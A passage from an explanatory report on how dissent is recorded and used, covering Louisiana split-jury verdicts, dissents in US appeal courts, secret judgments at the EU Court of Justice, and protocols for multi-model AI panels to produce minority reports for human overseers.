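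Missing records probably hide some split verdicts among the exonerated. The Innocence Project counted a verdict as split only if it could confirm the vote, and treated the rest as possible splits. In one trial, the judge collected the jurors' written votes and called the verdict legal, but never put the count on record. If five of the 19 unconfirmed verdicts in the 2022 list were split, the share of split verdicts would be 64%. The general rate has gaps too, because many trial records lack vote counts, according to Biz New Orleans' *An Odd Louisiana Law Discriminates And Drives Incarceration*, which carries The Advocate's analysis. The two sets of trials also come from different periods, since several of the exonerated people went to trial in the 1980s and 1990s.

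The way lawyers choose cases could make split verdicts look more or less informative than they are. The Innocence Project gives priority to convictions that rest on weak evidence, which also divides juries, so lawyers may find more of the wrongful convictions that came from split juries. Since the Ramos ruling, a split verdict has itself been a reason to reopen a case. Jermaine Hudson's lawyers challenged his 10–2 conviction for armed robbery on that ground. He was about to plead guilty in return for his release when his accuser admitted inventing the robbery. Five of the six cases that the 2022 list added to the comparison were split verdicts.

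Selection can also work the other way. Exoneration usually requires new evidence, such as a DNA match or a police report the prosecution withheld. A conviction that looked solid at trial, perhaps because of a confident but mistaken eyewitness, is therefore easier to overturn than one that was always doubtful but where nothing new has emerged. Juries are more likely to have split on the doubtful cases, so wrongful convictions by split juries may be especially hard to prove.

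Race complicates the comparison further. The Advocate found that split juries across Louisiana convicted Black defendants about 30% more often than white defendants. Fifteen of the 20 people in the 2022 list are Black (the brief elsewhere gives "nearly 90%", which doesn't match its own list). If Black defendants are also more likely to be wrongly accused, for example because witnesses misidentify them, then split verdicts and wrongful convictions will occur together even if a split adds no evidence about the particular case. But prosecutors have also removed Black jurors disproportionately, and juries in The Advocate's data had on average two fewer Black members than their parish's population would predict. If the missing jurors would have objected to weak cases, some wrongful convictions were unanimous only because those jurors were absent.

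In the trials of the 20 exonerated people, majorities overrode Black jurors more often than white jurors. They overrode 16 of 68 votes by Black jurors (24%) and eight of 125 by white jurors (6%), counting only jurors whose race and vote the Innocence Project could establish. All of these dissenters were right to oppose conviction, but the sample includes only trials of innocent defendants, so it doesn't show how often Black or white dissenters were right across all trials. Still, the pattern shows that a rule for ignoring small minorities can repeatedly silence members of the same group, including when they have noticed something the majority missed.

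Jurors also don't have to believe a defendant is innocent to vote for acquittal. A juror who votes to acquit a guilty person because the evidence is too weak has done the job correctly. If 6.4% of split convictions are wrongful, the defendant was innocent in only about one case in 16, but the dissenters may have been right much more often that the evidence was too weak to convict.

### Louisiana's mistrials after the change

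Louisiana's voters ended split verdicts for future cases in 2018, before the Supreme Court's ruling. The National Criminal Justice Association's *Louisiana Court Refuses to Budge on Non-Unanimous Verdicts* reports that the state's highest court later declined to extend the change to as many as 1,500 prisoners whom split juries had already convicted. Some district attorneys had warned that requiring unanimity would produce many hung juries.

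There was good reason to expect more hung juries under a unanimity rule. In the four courts that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied, 18 of 43 hung juries had no more than two jurors in the minority at the end, so a 10–2 rule would have turned up to 42% of them into verdicts. The Louisiana figures suggested an even larger effect. If about 40% of the 993 convictions in The Advocate's analysis had holdouts, roughly 400 verdicts were split, in a period when the newspaper counted nearly 2,000 trials by 12-member juries. If all those holdouts had kept their position under a unanimity rule, at least another fifth of trials would have ended without a verdict.

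The expected surge in hung juries did not happen. The Times-Picayune/The Advocate collected results from seven of the state's busiest judicial districts, which hold more than half of its jury trials, according to the newspaper's article (reposted by Death Penalty News, 2024). After the change, 24 of 542 juries (4.4%) hung on at least one charge, compared with 4.6% in the earlier data. There were too few hung juries to rule out a rise of one or two percentage points, but a 20-point rise would have been apparent.

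Jurors who would once have been outvoted must therefore be doing something other than blocking verdicts. Lawyers told the newspaper that juries now deliberate longer, and the National Criminal Justice Association says they may reach more compromise verdicts, convicting on a lesser charge when they can't agree on the most serious. Prosecutors also choose jurors more cautiously and sometimes negotiate more fully over pleas, so fewer doubtful cases may reach a jury. Some dissenters have presumably persuaded the other jurors or been persuaded by them, and others have probably given in, as three-quarters of the dissenters did in Waters and Hans's data.

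The new rule gives objectors more influence in the jury room but leaves less record of their objections. Under the old rule, a court that recorded the count could see that two jurors had voted "not guilty". A conviction now always appears as 12–0, even if two jurors gave in on the third day. An appeal court therefore sees no dissenting votes, and it has no written reasons to review because jurors, unlike judges, don't explain their decisions.

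## Appeal courts: whether written dissents predict reversal

The written dissent in American appeal courts is the closest human counterpart to a minority report for an overseer. Three judges hear most federal appeals. When two agree, their answer decides the case and their written opinion guides later courts. The third judge may write a dissent, which gives reasons for disagreeing but has no legal force. The court publishes both, so anyone who later considers reopening the case can read the argument against the result.

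Each panel belongs to a regional court called a circuit. The losing side can ask all of the circuit's active judges to rehear the case "en banc", or ask the Supreme Court to take it. Full circuits rehear about 1% of published decisions, and the Supreme Court accepts a tiny fraction of the cases it is asked to hear. Some judges write with the full circuit or the Supreme Court in mind. Above the Law's *R-E-S-P-E-C-T(ing) The Denial Of Rehearing En Banc* (2017) describes how Diarmuid O'Scannlain, a conservative judge on the Ninth Circuit, often published a dissent when his colleagues refused to rehear a case, and how these dissents often caught the Supreme Court's attention.

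### Why rare dissents carry more weight

A full court can't study every panel decision, so it needs a sign of which ones to review. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014), in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, use a mathematical model to show how a dissent can provide one. In the model, the panel's judges know the facts of the case, while the higher court sees only the result and whether anyone dissented. Writing a dissent and reviewing a case both take effort, but a review reveals the facts, and the higher court then reverses any decision it disagrees with. A judge who dissents only to get a decision reversed therefore has no reason to dissent from one the higher court would uphold.

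The higher court still can't tell from a dissent how serious the error is. Suppose a panel makes 1,000 decisions. The higher court would strongly disagree with 50 of them and mildly disagree with another 150, and it has time to review 50. If a judge dissents only from the 50 worst, the court finds a serious error in every case it reviews. If the judge dissents from all 200, the court finds serious errors in only about 12 of the 50 cases it reviews. If the judge dissents every time, the court finds two or three, no better than if it chose cases at random.

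Beim and colleagues conclude that even a judge who wants exactly what the higher court wants will dissent too often, because the judge thinks about correcting the decision at hand and not about how each extra dissent weakens the next one. Frequent dissents can also make the majority less careful, because it has less to fear from them if the higher court will probably ignore them.

### Rehearings and reversals after a dissent

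The same researchers tested these ideas in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2016). They collected 5,589 published panel decisions from 1986 to 2002, including 792 that full circuits reheard, and weighted the sample to correct for the large number of rehearings. They estimated each judge's politics from those of the appointing president and the judge's home-state senators.

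The main results concern decisions that a full court had some reason to distrust, such as a liberal ruling by a panel more liberal than the court as a whole. The table compares unanimous decisions of this kind with those in which one judge dissented. The dissenter is the panel member whose politics leaned furthest in the full court's direction.

| Political distance between panel and full court | Reheard if unanimous | Reheard after a dissent |
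|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible | 5% | 51% |
| Greater than for three-quarters of panels | 0.7% | 11% |
| Almost none | 0.3% | 4% |

In every row, a rehearing was at least ten times as likely when a judge dissented. The 51% figure is the most striking but the least typical, because few panels are that far from their full court. Its true value could be anywhere from 28% to 71%. For most panels, about nine in ten dissents did not lead to a rehearing.

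The dissenter's politics also mattered. When the dissenter had the same politics as the panel's majority, the chance of a rehearing was 17%, compared with 3% when their politics were as far apart as possible. This fits the theory. A conservative judge might object to almost any liberal ruling, so an objection from a fellow liberal is better evidence that something is seriously wrong.

Full courts reversed 68% of the decisions they reheard. Among the distrusted decisions, reversal was more likely after a dissent than after a unanimous vote, but the difference was much smaller than for rehearing. The researchers' estimates imply that a dissent raises the chance of reversal from a little under 60% to a little under 80% if the panel, the dissenter and the full court all have the same politics.

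Dissents by other members of the panel were even less informative about what the full court would decide. They multiplied the odds of a rehearing by about 12 but the odds of reversal by only about 1.4, and that increase could be due to chance.

Comparing only the reheard cases probably understates how well a dissent predicts reversal, because full courts rarely rehear unanimous decisions, and the few they do rehear presumably looked doubtful for some other reason. Comparing all decisions overstates it. Of the decisions by the most distant panels, full courts eventually reversed about 4% of the unanimous ones and more than 40% of those with a dissent, but they reheard the ones with a dissent ten times as often. Nobody knows how many of the other unanimous decisions they would have reversed. An overseer who reviews only split votes likewise doesn't know how many unanimous decisions a review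 would have overturned.

These figures also can't show whether the written reasons matter, because Beim and colleagues recorded who dissented but not what they argued. A full court might learn most of what it needs from knowing that a particular judge disagreed. Hard or important cases may also produce both dissents and rehearings, in which case some of the rehearings would have happened without the dissents.

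### Influence without a published dissent

Disagreement among judges can also affect a decision before anyone publishes a dissent. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, Cross and Tiller (1998) studied decisions from 1991 to 1995 in which the federal appeal court in Washington, DC, dealt with the Chevron doctrine. This doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, required courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. When that meant accepting a policy the majority's party would be expected to dislike, panels whose judges all came from one party accepted the agency's reading 33% of the time (7 of 21), compared with 62% (47 of 76) for panels with one judge from the other party.

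The lone judge couldn't outvote the other two, but could threaten to expose a majority that was bending the law. Cross and Tiller doubt that fear of reversal explains the whole effect. Republican panels often accepted liberal policies even though the Supreme Court reviewed few of these cases and had a Republican majority. Cross and Tiller suggest that the lone judge makes colleagues notice their own bias. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, offer the less flattering explanation that judges who don't feel strongly about a case give way to one who does, to avoid ill will and perhaps to earn a favour later.

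Cross and Tiller's finding may not hold up. Their sample had only 21 one-party panels, so the real gap could be as small as five percentage points. *The Federalist Society's Chevron Deference Dilemma*, in Law & Liberty, presents a much larger study of Chevron cases, in which mixed panels were no more likely than one-party panels to apply the doctrine or to rule for the agency.

Death penalty appeals provide stronger evidence. *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review* (Beim and Kastellec, 2014) examined 1,412 of them from 1983 to 2012. Panels of three judges appointed by Democrats granted the prisoner some relief 51% of the time. The rate was 31% for panels with one Republican appointee, 22% with two, and 15% with three. Courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain these gaps.

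Judges who sat with two appointees of the other party rarely needed to dissent once the majority had moved toward their position. Republican appointees sitting with two Democratic appointees dissented from 24% of decisions that granted relief but only 0.4% of those that denied it. A count of published dissents therefore misses cases in which an objection changed the result. It also misses cases in which a judge disagreed but did not say so.

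### What dissenting costs a judge

Epstein, Landes and Posner tried to explain why judges who disagree with a decision may not dissent. They found dissents in 2.6% of all federal appeals decided between 1990 and 2007, and in 7.8% of a sample of 1,025 published decisions. The Supreme Court's dissent rate was 62%.

Part of that gap comes from the number of judges. If each judge independently has a 90% chance of favouring the same side, the chance of disagreement rises from 27% with three judges to 61% with nine. But the Supreme Court's dissent rate is about eight times the rate for published appeals, so the number of judges can't explain the whole gap. The Supreme Court also takes harder cases, and its members have more time because they each write only eight to ten majority opinions a year, compared with about 54 for an appeal judge.

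Writing a dissent takes work and creates more for the other judges on the panel. In published appeals, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when someone dissented and 3,354 when nobody did. The difference was still about 1,380 words after controlling for the type of case and whether the panel reversed the lower court. The paper's introduction puts the increase at 20%, which doesn't match its tables. Epstein and colleagues argue that the other judges resent the extra work and may cooperate less later. They found fewer dissents in circuits with heavier caseloads and in circuits with fewer judges, where the same people sit together more often.

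An example in their paper shows how many disagreements this could hide. They imagine a circuit with seven Democratic and five Republican appointees, in which judges from different parties disagree on 40% of cases. If an outnumbered judge who disagrees writes a dissent a quarter of the time, about 8% of cases have a dissent, which is close to the real rate. If such judges always dissented, about 32% of cases would have one. Other assumptions could also produce 8%, so the example doesn't establish how much disagreement goes unrecorded.

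Resentment may be a smaller drawback of dissent than they suggest. A judge on the D.C. Circuit writes in *The Behavior of Federal Judges: A View from the D.C. Circuit* (2015) that its members had got on very well for 20 years. Yet the court's dissent rate was 4.6%, the second highest of the 12 circuits; the lowest was 1.0%.

Dissenting brings modest rewards. A dissent makes Supreme Court review more likely, but review remains very unlikely. Later courts also rarely cite dissents. When one Supreme Court justice published a dissent, the Court later cited it 0.24 times on average, compared with 7.8 times for the majority opinion in the same case.

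Epstein and colleagues conclude from this that published dissents are "usually mistakes". If a judge could show that the majority had misread the facts or the law, they argue, the majority would compromise or give in, and no dissent would be published. The dissents that remain would mostly come from judges who couldn't prove their case. This is a useful warning about any record of final disagreements, which may omit the best objections because they have already succeeded. But the low number of citations is weak evidence for their conclusion, because lower courts have to follow majority opinions and so have little reason to cite a dissent even when it is right. The higher reversal rate after some dissents also suggests that majorities don't give in to every objection that would persuade a reviewing court.

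### Why reversal is a poor measure of error

A reversal shows that the reviewing judges disagreed with the panel, but not that the panel was wrong. In Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec's model, an "error" is a decision that the higher court would have made differently.

In death penalty cases, a dissent's chance of success could depend on which judges read it. In circuits where most judges were Republican appointees, the estimated chance of a rehearing was 26% when a judge dissented from a decision in the prisoner's favour, but 12% when a judge dissented from a decision against the prisoner. For unanimous decisions of either kind, it was about 2%. One explanation is that the Supreme Court's death penalty law was conservative in this period, so decisions for the prisoner departed from it more often. But the pattern was reversed in circuits where most judges were Democratic appointees. Beim and Kastellec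 had few such cases, though, and the difference was clear only where Democratic appointees were a very large majority.

When a later court adopts an old dissent, this doesn't prove that the dissenter was right, because presidents may have appointed more judges who think like the dissenter. *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Spriggs and Hansford, 2001) examines when the Supreme Court overruled its own decisions between its 1946 and 1995 terms. The Court was more likely to overrule a decision when the current justices' politics were further from it, or when the Court had already treated it unfavourably. It was less likely to overrule decisions that interpreted a statute.

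Legal rulings can't be checked against known correct answers, so court data can't settle which of these explanations is right or provide a minority-correct rate. Appeals show that some dissents help reviewers find decisions they would want to change, which is useful to an overseer but is weaker evidence of how often dissenters are right.

### Courts that publish a single judgment

Many appeal courts outside the United States don't publish dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union, for example, issues one judgment for each case. Its judges deliberate in secret, and the judgment doesn't show whether any of them disagreed.

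One argument against publishing dissents at the EU's Court of Justice is that they could weaken its authority. The Court depends on judges and governments in 27 countries to carry out its rulings, and a government that lost by eight votes to seven could use the dissent to justify ignoring the result. Another argument is that secrecy protects individual judges. They serve six-year terms that their governments can renew, so a judge who publicly voted against the government at home might lose the job. The second argument is weaker where judges can't be reappointed. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose judges serve a single nine-year term, publishes dissents.

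Secrecy also gives judges who disagree more reason to keep negotiating over the wording, because they can't publish a dissent. The majority may accept changes so that everyone can support the text. These changes can improve the judgment by incorporating the objection, but they can also produce vague wording that hides the disagreement and leaves later courts to guess what the judges meant.

Supporters of dissent reply that secrecy lets judges avoid hard questions. Beim and Kastellec quote Thomas Jefferson's complaint that it protected "the lazy, the modest and the incompetent" from having to work out their own opinions. They also cite Justice William Brennan, who argued that a dissent forces the majority to answer the strongest points against it. The length of U.S. Supreme Court opinions gives Brennan's argument some support. In cases with one dissent, the majority's opinion was clearly longer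 only if it mentioned the dissent, so at least some of the extra words were probably a reply.

The Court of Justice has a partial substitute for written dissents. In many cases, an independent legal adviser called an Advocate General publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges decide. The judges don't have to follow it, and when they don't, readers can see a serious argument for a different result without learning how any judge voted. A panel of models could likewise publish the best argument against its answer without saying which model made it. But this would withhold useful information, since who dissented made a large difference to full courts.

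### What carries over to models

The most useful lesson for a panel of models is to interpret each objection in light of how often its author objects, and to what. A model instructed to challenge every answer is like the judge who always dissents. The "Rigorous Auditor" in He and colleagues' panel had a milder version of this problem.

A judge's dissent is informative because writing it takes effort, so the judge saves it for cases that seem to matter. A model can write a thousand dissents with almost no effort. Making models dissent less often wouldn't be enough, because a model told to object to only 2% of answers might choose those answers badly. An operator could limit how many objections each model may send for review, but would still have to check that the model used them on the most serious errors.

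An operator can check whether a model's dissents are correct in a way that isn't possible for judges, by giving the panel questions with known answers and counting how often each model's objections are right. If the operator relies instead on a reviewing model with training similar to the dissenter's, agreement between the two may reflect only a shared bias, much as a reversal may reflect only the politics that the reviewing judges share with the dissenter.

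The case for keeping dissents secret is weaker for models than for judges. A model has no job to lose, although it may still change its answer to match the other models. Publishing a dissent may reduce users' trust in the panel's answer, but a 2-1 vote may be a good reason to trust it less.

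## Writing a minority report: protocols and their costs

Unlike a judge, who can choose to write a dissent, a panel of models produces one only if its designer has programmed it to preserve the objection and its reasons through the discussion and attach them to the answer. Prakash built a system called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI) to do this in every session.

### How DCI works

DCI gives different roles to four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that is now old. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer suggests unusual options, the Challenger looks for risks and weak assumptions, and the Integrator combines the ideas. A session has eight steps:

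1. Each model privately submits its view of the problem, its proposals, its concerns and its confidence.
2. The program merges duplicate proposals and keeps at most five options.
3. The models discuss the options using 14 kinds of labelled move. A "challenge" tests a weakness or an assumption, a "bridge" connects two positions, and an "update" announces a change of mind.
4. The program stores disagreements in a shared workspace, with the evidence for each side and what would resolve them.
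5. The models revise the options, reduce them to three finalists and score each finalist.
6. The session can close if one option is clearly ahead, if most members back it, or if nobody has a fatal objection. Otherwise the models discuss the options for one more round.
7. If they still haven't settled on an option, the program forces a decision, starting with whichever option wins the most head-to-head comparisons. If every other tie-break fails, the Integrator chooses between the top two.
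8. The program issues a packet with the chosen option, the unresolved objections, a minority report, the next steps and the conditions for reopening the decision.

The scoring in step 5 multiplies each model's scores by its stated confidence, so a dissenter that reports low confidence has less influence on the choice. The packet partly makes up for this by recording the dissenter's reasons and confidence.

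In one of Prakash's examples, four engineers have three months to build software that handles 100,000 events a second, counts each event exactly once and keeps a full audit trail. The Explorer proposes a permanent ledger in which each batch of events links to the previous one. The Challenger objects that such a small team could not build it in time. The models settle on a simpler design that lets an event arrive twice and ignores the duplicate. The packet lists conditions for reopening the decision, such as traffic growing tenfold or the team losing more people or time.

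According to the minority report in this example, the ledger would be better for auditing but is impractical for this team. That is hardly a dissent, since it accepts the majority's main argument and gives the reader no reason to doubt the decision. DCI's published code always builds a minority report from the finalists and the discussion record, even if no model still prefers a losing option.

### What the test of DCI measured

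Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks, including software design, policy questions, risk analysis and five routine decisions. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored the answers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as completeness, reasoning and how well they identified risks, with no human raters.

| System | All 45 tasks | Divided information (5) | Routine (5) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
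| Single model | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four answers, a judge picks one | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| One model, several attempts | 8.65 | 9.08 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate. More than half of that advantage came from the ten software-design tasks, on which debate scored only 5.78. On the other 30, the gap was about 0.5 points. Preserving dissent should help most when experts might reasonably disagree about the answer, as they might on five of the tasks. DCI scored 8.15 on those five, compared with 8.24 for debate and 8.87 for a single model.

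Across all 45 tasks, DCI scored 0.60 points below a single model and used about 62 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). It did worst on routine decisions, where its members invented disagreements about simple problems. Prakash also tried removing the roles, the labelled moves or the closing procedure. Each reduced version scored at least as well as the full system, though the differences could be chance. The test therefore doesn't show that any of these parts is necessary.

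GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 re-scored 20 of the answers and also rated DCI above debate, but model judges can agree with each other and still differ from people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared models' ratings of opinion summaries with human ratings and found correlations below 0.4. Some of that mismatch is variation between people, because each human rating came from only one person. Still, the low correlations are a reason to give little weight to differences of half a point.

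DCI produced a minority report in 98% of sessions, which is too often for the mere presence of a report to work as a warning. Suppose one decision in ten is wrong and every wrong decision comes with a minority report. If 98% of all decisions have one, seeing a report raises the chance of error only from 10% to 10.2%. The reader would have to judge each report by its contents, and the format doesn't separate serious objections from those the program included only to fill the space. Prakash did not test whether the reports predicted errors.

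How a session closed might be a better warning. The program had to force a decision in 51% of sessions, and the packet records when this happens. A forced decision at least shows that the models didn't settle the question themselves. Nobody has yet checked whether forced decisions are worse.

None of the other systems produced minority reports, but Prakash doesn't mention asking them for any. A fairer comparison would have added one instruction to the debate asking members who still disagreed to explain why. If an overseer only wants a list of possible objections, a single model may be enough. The single model listed an average of 7.3 objections and 10.5 risks per task, compared with DCI's 3.8 and 4.3. Those objections show what a model can think of when asked to be careful, not that another model reached a different answer.

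### Facts that only one member has

DCI clearly beat a single model only on the divided-information tasks, by 0.31 points. These tasks require combining facts or perspectives that no one member has in full, but the single model received the whole problem, and DCI's published code gives it to all four members too. The tasks therefore seem to test how well a system combines different considerations, rather than whether its members share facts the others lack.

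Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this more directly in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents must choose whether to send people to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City and East Town have shelter or supplies and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact. One knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know part of why the tunnel to East Town is blocked. Together, the four private facts show that North Hill, which people can still reach by road, is the only safe choice.

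Across 65 tasks like this and 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of such experiments, which found that groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one person knows.

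These tasks show why saving the first votes is not enough. Before discussion, almost every GPT-4.1 agent preferred a wrong answer on the three tasks, so an overseer could not have identified the right one from the votes. A record of each member's facts would have contained everything needed to find it. When Li and colleagues had each agent disclose all its information at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Just telling agents to share everything worked less well, with 46.7% accuracy on the three-task set.

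A short protocol also helped. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two important facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. Gemini's starting figure is hard to reconcile with its 55.0% across all 65 tasks, so the usual gain may be smaller. The test doesn't separate the effects of sharing facts and asking for objections, but the success of full disclosure suggests that sharing facts accounted for most of the gain.

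Wan and colleagues found that facts can also disappear after members have shared them. Members tended to keep general claims and drop specific details, which can distort what remains. A model judged that even the combined facts surviving after three rounds would give a misleading picture of the issue in 65% of ethical cases and 58% of news cases. Whoever writes the minority report should therefore take the facts from the members' original statements, not from the last round.

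Mixing models may not prevent this loss. On news topics, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts, while a group of three GPT models kept 36%. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing model families slows the loss. But all-Gemini and all-Qwen groups kept 65% and 72%, so the mixed group may have done better than the GPT group only because it included models that keep more facts anyway.

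A minority report also needs sources for its facts, because an objection can be based on a falsehood. When Wan and colleagues gave one member of each group false information and an opposing position, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs repeated some of the false information.

### Other ways to keep disagreement visible

When a policy question has no correct answer, an overseer may want to know which values support which option. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) describes a system for such questions, the AI Council, in which three models each argue for one option. Seven evaluators then read the debate and rank the options from assigned perspectives, such as security or simplicity, without seeing one another's rankings.

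When all the evaluators were copies of one small model, they tended to agree regardless of their perspectives. Using different models reduced this agreement. The most popular option's average share of the seven first-choice votes fell from 5.6 to 4.5 on a child-welfare question and from 4.5 to 3.4 on a housing question.

Some of the new disagreement may have come from models failing to play their roles. Three evaluators had the same instruction to put security first, but one of them often argued about performance instead. Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how closely each evaluator's reasoning followed its assigned values. Among pairs of perspectives that should have conflicted, both sides followed their assigned values in only about half of cases. An overseer could mistake disagreements in the other cases for real conflicts of values.

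Sela then gave more weight to the evaluators with the most faithful reasoning. This made the result less one-sided for child welfare but slightly more one-sided for housing, where the two highest-rated perspectives tended to favour deregulation. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted results, which is sensible given that weighting changed the winner in 19 of 35 housing runs.

Other designs let users see the disagreement while they work. In *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), the user joins a discussion with two models and a moderator, while another model lists points of agreement and open questions and maps the arguments. All 12 people who tried it said that it helped them consider several perspectives, but the study did not measure whether they made better decisions. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes about data centres, gives two simulated participants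 the same evidence and sets out their exchange in a table.

These systems still rely on a model to summarise objections, and models do this unevenly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions about public issues and found that their summaries under-represented minority views. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes measuring how much of each important objection a summary omits. A program compares the objection with every clause of the summary and finds the closest match in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The objection then adds

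importance × (1 − closest match)

to the summary's "erasure" score.

In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 people discussing city transport are concerned about disability access. The draft summary mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, their main point. Their concern has an importance of 0.85 and a closest match of 0.52, so an objection with those values would add about 0.41. Zaghouani would flag any match below 0.7 and let participants challenge the wording. A panel could likewise ask the dissenting model to check the account of its objection.

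The similarity score might count "vehicles need not be wheelchair-accessible" as a good match for "vehicles must be wheelchair-accessible" because the wording is nearly the same. Zaghouani also proposes rewriting the summary without a particular contribution to see whether that contribution made any difference. The system is still a plan, with no test results yet.

### Assigned and real dissent

Designers can also create disagreement by telling a member to object. One reason to do so is that dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 three-person groups to choose the best of four job candidates, with information divided among the members. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members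 preferred different candidates did significantly better, even if all of those candidates were wrong. They did better still if one member already favoured the right candidate.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the benefit of dissent mainly to more intense discussion, and partly to a fairer balance between facts everyone knew and facts only one person knew. The minority-correct rate is therefore an incomplete measure of the value of dissent during a discussion, because a wrong objection can prompt someone else to mention the fact that settles the question.

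The disagreements in that experiment were real preferences. A devil's advocate, who argues against the group because someone asked for it, seems to help people less. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants discussed how much compensation to award. The other members' arguments were scripted. Some participants believed the dissenter sincerely disagreed, while others knew the experimenter had asked for the objection. The dissenter made the same arguments in both cases, but the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

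That left open whether the problem was that group members didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three devil's advocates.

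Among AI models, the effect of assigned dissent varies widely. Li and colleagues told some members of four-agent groups to take an adversarial stance. Having one such member raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% and GPT-5 mini's from 0% to 28%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Even if the adversarial Gemini agent always answered wrong, its own errors would explain at most 25 points of the drop, so it must also have misled the others or kept them from agreeing. The best number of adversarial members ranged from none to all four. The test used only three tasks, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that the same instruction helped some models and badly hurt another.

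Making models less likely to change their answers doesn't reliably help either. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention that reduced how often debaters adopted their peers' answers. It prevented good changes as well as bad ones and didn't detectably improve accuracy.

When an assigned critic objects to every answer, the objection itself is no warning, so an overseer can learn only from the critic's arguments. It is unclear whether a model can be sincere in the way a person can, but a program can distinguish assigned dissent from a model's own by checking how the model answers when it works alone, without any instruction to disagree. If that answer differs from the group's, the dissent is real enough to count as a vote. An assigned critic's objection may still contain a useful fact, but the report should label it as assigned.

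### What a useful report contains

A protocol simpler than DCI can produce a useful minority report. If a program saves every model's answer before discussion, it already has most of the material, and the dissenting model can write the rest in one extra step. The evidence is stronger for some items than for others.

| What to include | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The votes before and after discussion | Debate can turn a split vote for a wrong answer into a unanimous one. |
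| Which model dissented, how often it objects and how often it has been right | An objection means more from a judge who shares the majority's politics, or from a panel's strongest model. |
| Whether anyone told it to object | Nemeth and colleagues found that people benefited more from sincere dissent. Most of Minority Sentinel's wrong reversals favoured a model with instructions to resist changing its answer. |
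| The dissenter's original facts, with sources, including any that nobody else had | Wan and colleagues found that discussion erases important facts. Li and colleagues found that disclosing all the facts greatly improved accuracy. |
| The first step at which the two sides' reasoning differs | Yang and colleagues' auditor examined these steps and chose answers more accurately than a majority vote. |
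| What evidence would settle the disagreement | Searching for such evidence slightly improved Alur and colleagues' forecasts. Prakash includes conditions for reopening a decision but did not test their value. |
| Whether the program had to force a decision | No one has tested this as a warning of error. |

If no model disagreed and none had a fact that counted against the answer, the program should record that and leave out the minority report. Otherwise reports will accompany nearly every decision, as they did in DCI, and overseers will have little reason to read them.

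For the medical scan, a report might read: "Before discussion, two models found nothing concerning and one suspected cancer. The dissenting model was not instructed to object. It reported a small shadow in the upper left lung that neither of the others mentioned. It has objected to 4% of scans with known results and was right in a third of those cases. Comparing this scan with an earlier one would show whether the shadow is new."

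## When an overseer should see dissent, and what people do with it

Reading a minority report takes time, and checking its claims takes more, so an overseer needs a rule for choosing which objections to review. The choice also depends on who the overseer is, because someone who sees a dissenting answer may use it to catch an error or may abandon a correct answer.

### When a review pays for itself

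It makes sense to review a case when

chance of error × chance that the reviewer catches it × cost of the error > cost of the review

The chance of error is the chance that the group's answer is wrong, given how its members voted. In the earlier example with 50 trap questions, the majority was wrong on about 26 of the 257 split votes, so a perfect reviewer would find an error in about one review in ten. Checking the splits is then worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than the time ten reviews take. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the threshold rises to twenty reviews, which is a little over three hours for a radiologist who needs ten minutes per scan. Catching a missed cancer is worth far more than three hours of work, but correcting a wrong label on a shopping site probably isn't.

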